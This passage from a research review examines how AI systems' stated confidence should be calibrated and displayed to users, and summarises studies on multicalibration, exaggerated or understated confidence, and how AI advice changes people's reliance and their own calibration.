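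Both methods train the model on whether its own answers were right, so it can learn to express doubt without data on human confidence. But they need an answer key, which would have been the experts' own diagnoses for the urinary infections and a vote for toxicity. Human soft labels are most useful for such tasks, where nobody can easily check whether the labels are calibrated.

### Benchmarks that use people as the yardstick

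If developers choose or adjust models to do well on a benchmark, it can pass on human errors, depending on its scoring formula. The divergence that Pavlovic and colleagues use differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so it too is lowest when the model reproduces the human shares. On the cacao question, a model that gave 99% to the right answer would have a divergence of about 4.2, while one that repeated people's mistake in the same proportions would get 0, the best possible score.

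GRACE, the trivia benchmark in which models and human teams compete to answer first, works differently, although Sung and colleagues describe it as grounded in human calibration. They consider the model's guess after each clue. Let c be the model's confidence, and let g be 1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. Let h be the share of the human teams' attempts up to that clue that were correct. The score for a question, called CalScore, is

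1 − rescaled average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c,

where the rescaling keeps the result between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

The human results only determine how much each clue counts toward a model's score. Early clues count most because few people can answer from them, and a user who doesn't know the answer is least likely to notice a confident mistake. A model gets no credit for matching people's confidence. Sung and colleagues want models to be at least as well calibrated as people.

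But CalScore doesn't reward good calibration either. If a guess has a probability p of being right, the expected value of g × c is (2p − 1) × c, so a model scores best by reporting 100% confidence in any guess that is more likely right than wrong and 0% in any that is more likely wrong. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.12 on average by reporting 60% and 0.20 by reporting 100%.

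Accuracy also heavily affects the score, since only a model that is always right can score perfectly. As a result, CalScore can rank models differently from the usual measures. With stated confidence, GPT-4o had a better ECE than GPT-4 (0.22 versus 0.26) and a slightly better Brier score, but GPT-4 had the better CalScore. With token probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B had the best Brier score of the six models tested but only the fourth-best CalScore.

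All six models scored worse with the human weights than without them. Sung and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models are especially badly calibrated compared with people. Lower accuracy could also explain the worse scores, because the weights emphasise the early clues, and even GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right less than half of the time until they had seen at least 90% of a question. The sample of questions was also selective, because the writers could see an older model's guesses while they worked and the instructions encouraged clues that would make it confidently wrong.

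The comparison of when people and models chose to answer is more convincing, because it separates confidence from accuracy. Fifteen quiz players wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would have buzzed in. On most questions, the players were more than 50% likely to buzz when their guess was right, while the models were less than 45% likely. The models were also usually more likely than the players to buzz when their guess was wrong. The players were practiced at judging whether they knew an answer, so they set a higher standard than most chatbot users would.

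## Fitting AI confidence to the user's own confidence

The training methods described so far ignore what the user already thinks. But a user who has formed an opinion before consulting an AI must combine her confidence with the AI's, and she can be misled even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. Two groups of researchers have therefore proposed adjusting the AI's confidence to the user, without making the AI copy human errors. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez treat the user's confidence as extra evidence about the outcome, which leaves the AI calibrated. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, exaggerate the AI's confidence because people often give good advice too little weight.

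### How a calibrated AI can mislead a sensible user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient who may or may not benefit. The doctor forms her own confidence that the patient will benefit, sees the AI's confidence, and decides. Treatment is worthwhile if the chance of benefit is above

threshold = loss from treating in vain / (loss from treating in vain + gain from treating successfully),

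where she measures both the loss and the gain against not treating.

The argument assumes that the doctor has information the AI lacks, perhaps from talking to the patient. Otherwise she could follow the AI. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) supports this assumption with a task in which people and an algorithm predicted whether human collaborations would succeed. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best of four groups of people was right 67.3% of the time. But among cases the algorithm couldn't distinguish, people's predictions contained information about the outcome.

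The argument also assumes that higher confidence, whether the doctor's or the AI's, never makes her less likely to treat. If she would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident, she would also treat when both are 80% confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a user rational. They prove that in some situations no rational user can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a good guide on average.

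Suppose an AI gives 60% confidence in 100 cases and 70% in another 100. The table shows how often patients benefit, depending on whether the doctor was confident beforehand.

| | AI gives 60% | AI gives 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor confident | 90% benefit (25 cases) | 75% benefit (80 cases) |
| Doctor unsure | 50% benefit (75 cases) | 50% benefit (20 cases) |
| All cases | 60% benefit | 70% benefit |

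The AI is calibrated, since 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60% and 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 50% = 70%. But when the doctor is confident, she should trust the AI's 60% more than its 70%, because the actual rates in those cases are 90% and 75%.

This could happen if the AI sees only a scan. When the scan is ambiguous and the AI gives 60%, the doctor is confident only if other evidence, such as the patient's history, strongly suggests that treatment will work. When the scan is clearer, she is often confident because of the scan itself, so her confidence mostly reflects information the AI has already used.

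Whether the reversal does harm depends on the threshold. Suppose that a successful treatment gains 1 point and a failed one loses 4, so the threshold is 80%. The best policy is to treat only the 25 patients for whom the doctor is confident and the AI gives 60%. This gains an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points per patient, or 12.5 in total. But a doctor who takes higher AI confidence to mean a higher chance of success can't treat them without also treating the 80 patients for whom she is confident and the AI gives 70%. Treating those 80 would lose 20 points, more than the 12.5 gained, so she does better to treat nobody. If the threshold were 60%, she would be right to treat both groups, and the reversal wouldn't matter.

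A better AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the AI's confidence equals the true probability given all the information available to it.

### Human-alignment and multicalibration

Human-alignment rules out such reversals. Let h be the user's confidence in the outcome and b the AI's. The AI is perfectly aligned with the user if

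P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Suppose the chance of the outcome never falls when the AI's confidence and the user's own confidence each rise or stay the same. A user who treats higher confidence as a sign that the outcome is more likely can then follow the best policy. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0 and no violation of this condition exceeds α, such a user can still come within 2.5α of the best possible average result.

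One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which computer scientists developed to make predictions fair to different groups of people. A multicalibrated AI is calibrated within each of several groups of cases, as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez group the cases by the user's confidence. Perfect multicalibration then means that

P(outcome | h, b) = b for every level of user confidence h.

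Calibrating the AI's confidence separately at each level of the user's confidence guarantees alignment. The chance of the outcome then equals the AI's confidence however confident the user is, so that chance can't fall unless the AI's confidence falls.

In the example, multicalibration changes the AI's 60% to 90% and its 70% to 75% when the doctor is confident, and changes both to 50% when she is unsure. She can now treat whenever the number is above 80%. The AI is still calibrated, and its Brier score improves from 0.225 to 0.205 because its confidence now includes what the doctor knows.

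In practice, a developer collects past cases with the user's confidence, the AI's confidence and the outcome. The developer groups the cases by the user's confidence, sorts each group into bins by the AI's confidence, and replaces the AI's confidence in each bin with the frequency of the outcome there. Four levels of user confidence with five bins each require 20 frequencies. Estimating each with a standard error of 5 points takes about 100 cases per bin, or 2,000 in total, and more if users rarely report some of the levels.

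The method doesn't require the user to be well calibrated. If a doctor says "99%" whenever she is confident but is right much less often, the developer can still measure how often the outcome occurs in those cases. As long as her overconfidence is stable, it does no harm and the AI doesn't reproduce it.

But the user has to state her confidence before the AI gives its own, and she shouldn't adjust the AI's number afterwards. A confident doctor who sees 90% and raises it to 95% because she agrees would be counting her evidence twice. Users may find this hard to avoid, since with an ordinary AI they have good reason to combine its opinion with theirs.

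### Tests with real users

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for misalignment in existing data on 471 Americans. The participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a comment was sarcastic and whether a person had a high income. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. On average, they moved further towards the AI's answer when its confidence was higher, as the argument assumes. The AI was almost perfectly aligned only on the city task, the only one where people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. On the income task, the worst violation of alignment was 30 points.

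The "AI" in these data was an average of other people's confidence, so copying human confidence didn't ensure that the advice fitted individual users.

These results are only suggestive. The tasks differed in many ways besides alignment, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge. Each task also had only about 32 questions, which they sorted into eight levels of AI confidence, or about four questions per level. One question with a surprising answer could therefore produce a large violation, however many people answered it.

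Their 2025 card game was a better test because it varied alignment within a single task. Of its 703 participants, about 100 were in each of four groups, and 302 supplied the data for multicalibration. Each person played 24 rounds, winning or losing a point in each, and received a bonus of 12 pence per point. The "towards" and "away" groups saw cards biased towards or away from the AI's figure, and a third group saw unbiased cards. The fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the "towards" group but received multicalibrated AI confidence. The table shows how often participants' final choice was the more common colour in the pile, compared with the "towards" group.

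| Group | Worst alignment violation | Difference after a wrong first guess | Difference after a right first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Towards" | 20 points | – | – |
| "Away" | 10 points | at least +15 points | −1 or −2 points |
| Unbiased cards | 6 points | at least +15 points | −1 or −2 points |
| "Towards", multicalibrated AI | 12 points | +2 points | +2 points |

Only the fourth group shows what a developer could gain by adjusting an AI, and the gain was 2 points. The 15-point differences don't show this because the groups saw different cards. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found decisive evidence for the 2-point gain when the first guess was right, but when it was wrong, the odds that there was any gain were only 2.6 to 1. They expect a larger effect with more data or finer bins, since the adjustment left a good deal of misalignment.

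The theorem doesn't explain the 15-point differences either. In their preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculate how well participants could have done with the best policy for reading both confidences in the natural direction. The result was nearly the same in every group, so misalignment had hardly lowered what participants could achieve, but people in the "towards" group fell further short of it.

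### Whether alignment makes the best policy easier to learn

Perhaps people in the "towards" group could have found a better policy with more practice. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly a user could learn when to trust an AI. They measure regret, the total value the user loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

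Without alignment, a learner has to find out separately what to do for each combination of the two confidences. With H levels of user confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, there are situations in which every learner's regret is at least of the order of

√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of her own confidence, such as "when I'm fairly sure, act if the AI gives more than 60%". A simple algorithm then keeps regret to the order of

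√(H × T × log T),

however many levels of confidence the AI uses. If H is small enough compared with log T, it drops out as well. In the card game, with four levels of user confidence and about a dozen of AI confidence, alignment reduces roughly 50 separate lessons to four cut-offs. Nobody could learn 50 lessons in 24 rounds.

The researchers replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to several learning algorithms, in 100 random orders. In every card group and on every earlier task except the income task, algorithms that assumed alignment had less regret than one that didn't. They succeeded even in the "towards" group because they need only part of what alignment requires, namely that the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's confidence rises and the user's stays the same. This condition roughly held in all the card groups, so difficulty in learning may not explain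 why the "towards" group did worse.

The learners in these tests were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The theory also assumes that the user always finds out what would have happened under the other choice, but a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such cases to future work, along with AI systems whose alignment changes over time.

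### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

The best argument for abandoning calibration is that people misuse calibrated advice. Suppose a user disagrees with an AI on a set of questions. She is 80% sure of her answers, while the AI is 70% confident in its own and is right 70% of the time. If she follows whichever is more confident, she keeps her answers and is right 30% of the time. If the AI displays 85% confidence instead, she switches and is right 70% of the time.

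Vodrahalli and colleagues built a statistical model of how people respond to advice. They used the same four kinds of task as the alignment study, with advice that was roughly calibrated (an ECE of 0.074). People changed their responses to the tasks only about half of the time after seeing the advice. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response and another to predict by how much. Both networks took as inputs the person's initial confidence, the advice, and characteristics such as age and sex.

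The researchers then searched for the display that would lead these simulated users to the best final answers. Let p be the AI's confidence in its preferred answer. The display shows a confidence p′ given by

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = α × log[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where α and β are the same for all users and neither is negative. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, 60% becomes 80%. The preferred answer never changes. The best fit had a large β, so even hesitant advice looked fairly confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that advice is of little use to people below a certain level of confidence.

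They tested the display on 50 new Americans per task, each of whom saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Accuracy improved more with exaggeration on nearly all the tasks. They then tested the same display, without refitting it, on 50 British participants for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 8.5 points higher with exaggeration on the paintings and 1.7 points higher on the cities. In the combined American and British data, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

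The tasks favoured exaggeration, however, because the advice was more accurate than the people. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people in the first round of data collection were right 64% of the time before seeing it and 76% afterwards. Almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. Telling them honestly how much more accurate the advice was might have worked too.

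Exaggeration can do great harm when the user is the better judge. Suppose the user in the example is an expert who really is right 80% of the time when she disagrees with the AI. Showing her 85% would lower her accuracy on those questions from 80% to 20%.

### Later results on altered confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that AI advice was less useful when the displayed confidence was too high or too low. They had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time in every condition but displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident one and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People followed the overconfident AI more often, but they also accepted more of its wrong advice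 (41% instead of 28%).

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Vodrahalli and colleagues saw their largest gains when the advice was right about 90% of the time, so people who followed it more often made few extra mistakes. They also fitted the exaggeration to people's behaviour, while Li and colleagues chose theirs to study the effects of miscalibration.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted the AI's displayed confidence using prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the parameter they chose, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79%, so the corrected display shows 90% to convey 79%. They tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel outdoor plans because of rain and 175 who decided on loans. Calibrating the AI hardly changed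 how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Adding the correction to the calibrated AI made people's decisions follow its predictions more closely in both tasks, although people didn't report trusting the AI more.

This shows that people responded more to the numbers, but not that they made better decisions. The correction also makes the displayed probabilities more extreme, which alone can strengthen the correlation if the random variation in people's responses stays the same.

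Understated confidence may teach users better than exaggerated confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, all participants saw a classifier's probabilities and later judged blood cells without the AI. Those who had seen the classifier's original, underconfident probabilities became better calibrated, with an ECE 4.6 points lower than before. Calibration didn't improve in a second group, who had seen the same classifier's probabilities after the researchers recalibrated them to match its accuracy. The first group mostly just became less extreme in general, without learning which cells were hard. So the display that improves decisions today may differ from the one that improves the user's judgment later.

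### Users who differ and change

Both proposals rely on data about users. Multicalibration needs the user's confidence in every case, which takes time to collect and may be a poor signal. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that helping people calibrate their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy, but made their reliance on AI more appropriate only in some respects. Multicalibration can correct consistent overconfidence, but it can't do much with confidence that is mostly noise, because the "confident" and "unsure" groups would then contain similar cases.

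People's calibration also depends on the response format, so a developer who collects users' confidence in one format and then asks for it in another may apply the wrong correction.

An adjustment that is right for users on average can be wrong for every individual. In the doctor example, the 90% might be an average of experienced doctors, who are right 98% of the time in such cases, and beginners, who are right 82% of the time. Both groups would see 90%. With a threshold of 85%, the beginners would treat patients they shouldn't. A separate correction for each doctor would solve this, but if each one needs 2,000 past cases, few doctors will have enough. Vodrahalli and colleagues also use one display for everyone, and Nizri and colleagues take their single parameter from an international survey.

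Users may also change once they start working with the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence moves towards the AI's, so data collected before they used it may no longer describe them. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a related problem in systems where a person and an AI jointly list possible answers. A developer can calibrate the AI in advance on past cases if it contributes once, after the person has finished. But if they take turns, the AI's contributions influence what the person does next, so calibration in advance no longer works. The developer would have to keep collecting data and updating the correction.

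### Honesty about altered numbers

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. The danger is greatest when someone takes the number literally. If the AI displays 85% when the true chance is 70%, the doctor with a threshold of 80% will treat the patient, at an average loss of 0.5 points. She would not have treated the patient if she had seen 70%. The number may also end up in a medical record, where other people will use it for decisions the developer never considered.

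Telling users about the distortion may not help. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on its answers. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, compared with 26% in the first experiment. But they trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results were no better overall.

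*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any version altered for teaching. Multicalibrated confidence needs no such label, because a developer can tell the user exactly what it means. A displayed 90% would mean the outcome occurred in 90% of past cases in which users were as confident as she is now and the AI's original confidence was about what it is in this case.

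## How AI confidence changes people's reliance

The proposals for adjusting AI confidence assume that people respond to it. In most experiments they do, accepting more advice when the AI expresses more confidence. But they rarely notice without help when that confidence is too high or too low. The AI's confidence also affects how sure people are of their own judgments.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

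In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and confidence, and then answers again. The informative cases are those in which the participant first disagreed with the AI. From these, researchers can calculate two rates:

acceptance of right advice = times the participant switched to the AI's answer / disagreements in which the AI was right

rejection of wrong advice = times the participant didn't switch to it / disagreements in which the AI was wrong.

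Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. A single acceptance rate would mix the two. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 50 of them. Each person accepts its advice 60 times. The first accepts right advice 40 times and wrong advice 20 times, and gets 70 answers right. The second accepts right and wrong advice 30 times each and gets 50 right, no better than tossing a coin.

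Even an ideal user would not score 100% on both rates. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements and the user has no way to tell which advice is right, the user should accept all of it, including the wrong advice. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing groups that received the same advice with different levels of confidence.

Some researchers instead count reliance as appropriate if people follow the AI more when its confidence is higher. *Are You Really Sure?* points out that people can meet this standard without making better decisions, because the AI's confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

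### Confidence that is too high or too low throughout

In the first city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, miscalibrated AI advice helped people less than calibrated advice, although every version of the AI was right 70% of the time. Forty-two people used each version, choosing among three cities for each photograph. They did 10 practice tasks and then 30 more, without learning which answers were right.

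Li and colleagues report how often people switched to the AI's answer as a share of all tasks, including those on which they already agreed with it. Calculating the two rates defined above requires knowing how often they disagreed. The rates in the table are therefore estimates, based on the assumptions that people's first answers were right 65% of the time (their average without help), whether or not the AI was right, and that their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong cities. These assumptions imply overall acceptance rates within 7 points of the reported ones. The lower half of the table comes from Li and colleagues' second experiment, in which they told people how the AI was calibrated.

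| AI's average confidence | Right advice accepted (estimate) | Wrong advice rejected (estimate) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, users not told | 48% | 64% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, users not told | 77% | 66% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, users not told | 77% | 50% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, users told | 57% | 61% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, users told | 78% | 65% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, users told | 56% | 62% | 8.0 points |

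People who weren't told about the miscalibration rejected more right advice from the underconfident AI and accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident one. If people simply followed higher numbers more often, they should also have accepted more of the overconfident AI's right advice and rejected more of the underconfident AI's wrong advice, but the study found neither benefit. With 42 people in each group, it could have missed such benefits, but accuracy improved significantly less with both miscalibrated versions than with the calibrated one.

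After the practice tasks, Li and colleagues asked people whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, which is fewer than would be expected from guessing, and the result was similar for the overconfident AI. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. They had little chance of noticing the miscalibration, because they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy over 10 tasks amounts to one wrong answer.

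In the second experiment, feedback on the practice tasks and a message about the AI's miscalibration helped most people recognise the problem but not make better decisions. Those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected right advice, which largely cancelled the benefit. Their trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the predictions were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people see the AI's overconfidence as arrogance, as they might with a colleague.

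The wording of the message may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that is twice the real one. Someone who corrected by that much would have treated an AI that was right 70% of the time as if it were right 60% of the time. But this can't explain the results for the underconfident AI, because overcorrecting for underconfidence would have made people follow it more often than the calibrated one.

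People can learn to correct an AI's confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. After each round, people learned whether they had judged correctly. The table shows how often they were right.

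| AI's confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with confidence that was too high or too low as with the standard version. Only the reversed version remained difficult, and 44% of those who saw it were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 rounds.

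The task was much easier than using a real AI. Li and Steyvers made the confidence of right and wrong answers so different that an ideal learner could have judged 97% of them correctly. Their formula implies that the standard AI was right about 96% of the time when it displayed 60% confidence, and about 4% of the time when it displayed 40%. People therefore only had to find one cut-off, such as believing any answer above 75%. They also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The experiment shows that people can learn to correct a constant error when feedback is immediate and the confidence is otherwise very informative. A doctor who learns months later whether a treatment worked is in a worse position to do this.

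### High confidence in wrong answers

Raising or lowering an AI's confidence uniformly doesn't change which answers it is most sure of. An AI can do more damage if it is sure of its wrong answers and unsure of its right ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI got 10 of them right and labelled its confidence in each answer high, medium or low. The label matched the outcome on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was the reverse on seven puzzles and medium on the other five.

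After seeing the AI's advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight puzzles where the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but by only 2 points on the other seven. When the AI was wrong with high confidence, about a third of the people who had started with the right answer gave it up, compared with about one in eight when it was wrong with low confidence. When the AI was right, most people who had started with a wrong answer switched if its confidence was high but kept their answer if its confidence was low.

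A single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, though Fregosi and colleagues call the eight puzzles "calibrated" and the seven "miscalibrated". A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A developer couldn't build an AI that gave only the "calibrated" kind of advice unless the AI could already identify its wrong answers. The difference between 20 points and 2 is better read as the effect of replacing confidence that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones with confidence that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

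Participants would have done better to ignore the confidence labels. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles, when guessing would give 20%, so copying every AI answer would have roughly doubled their score. The labels were high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one on only 8 of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance. Participants responded to the labels anyway, and had no feedback that might have taught them not to.

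The size of the effect is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. The seven puzzles may have been harder or come with less accurate advice. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed puzzles in a fixed order may have affected the results.

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested whether showing confidence is better than showing none. In the experiment, 135 people sorted blurred images into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. Some people saw only the classifier's first choice, and others saw its confidence in every category as shades of green. With the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, which was less accurate than people, it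 lowered the odds by 23%. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so we can't tell from this experiment whether low accuracy or poor calibration did the harm. The shades also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have mattered as much as its confidence.

### How sure the user is before and after

People's reliance also depends on how confident they are in their own judgment before they see the AI's. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and the AI's stated accuracy, either 51% or 80%. People whose confidence was above the median accepted the AI's prediction in 23% of the cases where they disagreed with it, and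 the others did so in 42%.

The AI's stated accuracy mattered less than people's own confidence. In disagreements with the AI, unsure people followed it 40% of the time when it was described as 51% accurate, while sure people followed it only 30% of the time when it was described as 80% accurate. According to the paper's abstract, shaping people's confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%, but that figure comes from comparing people who happened to be sure with those who happened to be unsure. The researchers didn't test whether changing someone's confidence would change their reliance by the same amount.

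*Are You Really Sure?* describes attempts to improve people's calibration directly. People's confidence moved closer to their accuracy when they thought of reasons why the opposite answer might be right, much as Koriat and colleagues had people do in 1980. Feedback on their calibration also did this, and people found it less demanding. In a later study with AI advice, better-calibrated people rejected less of the correct advice and performed better, but they accepted as much wrong advice as before.

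AI advice can also make people's calibration worse. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested this with yes-or-no questions that a program built by combining facts. One question was whether Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016. Each of the 1,161 people in the analysis answered 10 questions from a set of 2,000 and could then revise their answers. Before revising, some saw an answer from one of three language models, others saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence, and the rest saw neither.

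| What people saw | Accuracy: before, after | Mean confidence: before, after | Overconfidence score: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 0.03, 0.04 |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 0.04, 0.09 |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 0.06, 0.15 |

Advice made people more accurate, but it raised their confidence by more. Showing them the model's confidence had no significant further effect on accuracy and made their overconfidence worse. Their confidence had moved a long way towards the models' average on these questions, which was about 92%.

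The harm came mostly from answers in which the models were less confident. When a model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, its advice didn't make people more accurate, but their overconfidence score rose by at least 0.13. The models' accuracy fell much faster than their confidence. On the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to 10,000 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 80% when its confidence was 100%, but only about 41% when its confidence was 85%. At 41% accuracy, a user answering yes-or-no questions would do better to choose the opposite answer. But 85% confidence looks like a good reason to agree, and people had no way of knowing how often this model was wrong at that level.

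Sun and colleagues argue that more accurate answers can still leave people worse off. If someone only has to give an answer, excess confidence does no harm. But an investor who decides how much to stake may lose more from being too sure than she gains from being right more often.

People also infer confidence from how a model writes. In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared a language model's internal confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. Users overestimated the model's accuracy, especially when its explanations were longer. Matching the style of the explanations to the model's confidence narrowed the gap and helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. Long, assured explanations can therefore mislead users even when the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

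### Confidence that stays with the user

*As Confidence Aligns* tested whether an AI still influences people after it stops advising them. In the experiment, 270 Americans used facts such as age, education and occupation to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 tasks alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants were right 64% of the time.

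During the middle stage, participants stated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer to each question, so any change must have come from earlier questions. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. In the last stage, after the AI was gone, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. People who learned after each question whether they had been right were affected less, and by the last stage their gap was no longer significantly smaller than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while the person watched.

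Participants' accuracy hardly changed, so in the middle stage, moving towards the AI's confidence worsened calibration for the 201 of 270 participants who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. It improved calibration for only 25, who were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

Every participant saw the AI, so there is no control group to show how confidence would have changed with practice alone. The researchers point out that some people who started more confident than the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean would produce some of that change. The timing is stronger evidence that the AI had an effect, because the gap narrowed when the AI appeared and partly widened again when it was removed, which practice wouldn't explain.

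Whether AI support makes people overconfident or underconfident may depend on what they leave to the AI. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that people doing diagnostic tasks were best calibrated without AI support. Those who left the judgment to the AI became overconfident, while those who also relied on it to remember the evidence became underconfident.

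### When matching confidence helps people

People influence each other's confidence in much the same way. *As Confidence Aligns* summarises experiments that Dan Bang and colleagues published in 2017, in which people judged what they had seen and reported their confidence as a number. Group members' average confidence was more similar when they worked together than when they worked alone, even if their accuracy differed.

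This can be useful. Imagine two equally good judges who follow whichever of them is surer. Each is sure on half of the questions and unsure on the rest, and which questions one is sure about has nothing to do with which ones the other is sure about. Both are right 90% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure, or 75% overall. Suppose that the first says "95%" when sure and "85%" when unsure, while the second says "80%" and "60%". The first always prevails, and together they get 75% right, no better than either alone. If they agree to use the same numbers, they will follow a sure judge whenever at least one of them is sure, which happens on three quarters of the questions. Their accuracy is then

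0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%.

Matching confidence is a problem when one judge is much more accurate than the other, because it hides the difference. The accuracy gap was large in *As Confidence Aligns*, where the AI was right 80% of the time and the participants 64%. Only the participants adjusted their confidence, whereas two people can each adjust toward the other.

### Why copied confidence adds nothing

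The two judges benefit from using the same scale only because they are sure about different questions. Suppose that an AI replaces the second judge and copies the first judge's confidence on every question. Both are now sure on the same half of the questions, so following the surer one never helps, and accuracy falls back to 75%. In between, it depends on the correlation r between the two judges' confidence:

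accuracy = 82.5% − 7.5% × r.

Accuracy is 82.5% when r is 0 and 75% when r is 1. It would be 90% if r were −1, meaning the AI was sure exactly when the person was unsure.

The same point holds without these particular numbers. If the user's own confidence determines the AI's, then

P(AI is right | user's confidence, AI's confidence) = P(AI is right | user's confidence).

The user can't use the AI's confidence to decide when to defer, because it gives her no information she doesn't already have. Its answers can still be useful if the AI is right more often than she is. She should then follow it when they disagree, but she would learn that it is more accurate from its track record, not its confidence. An AI that copied the average person's confidence would give her some new information, since individuals differ from the average, but she still wouldn't know which of its answers to doubt.

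The answers from Sun and colleagues' participants fit this argument. Across questions, the correlation between people's average confidence and the models' was only 0.082. Only a handful of people answered each question, which makes the averages noisy and lowers the correlation, but the true relationship was probably still weak. Sun and colleagues think this helped, because unsure people received advice of ordinary quality. If the relationship had been stronger, unsure people would have received the models' worst advice, and the best advice would have gone to people who were already sure.

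Even so, people with advice were right 69% or 70% of the time, about as often as if they had always copied the model, since the three models averaged 70%. In the city experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, people with the calibrated AI were right about 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone and 65% for people alone.

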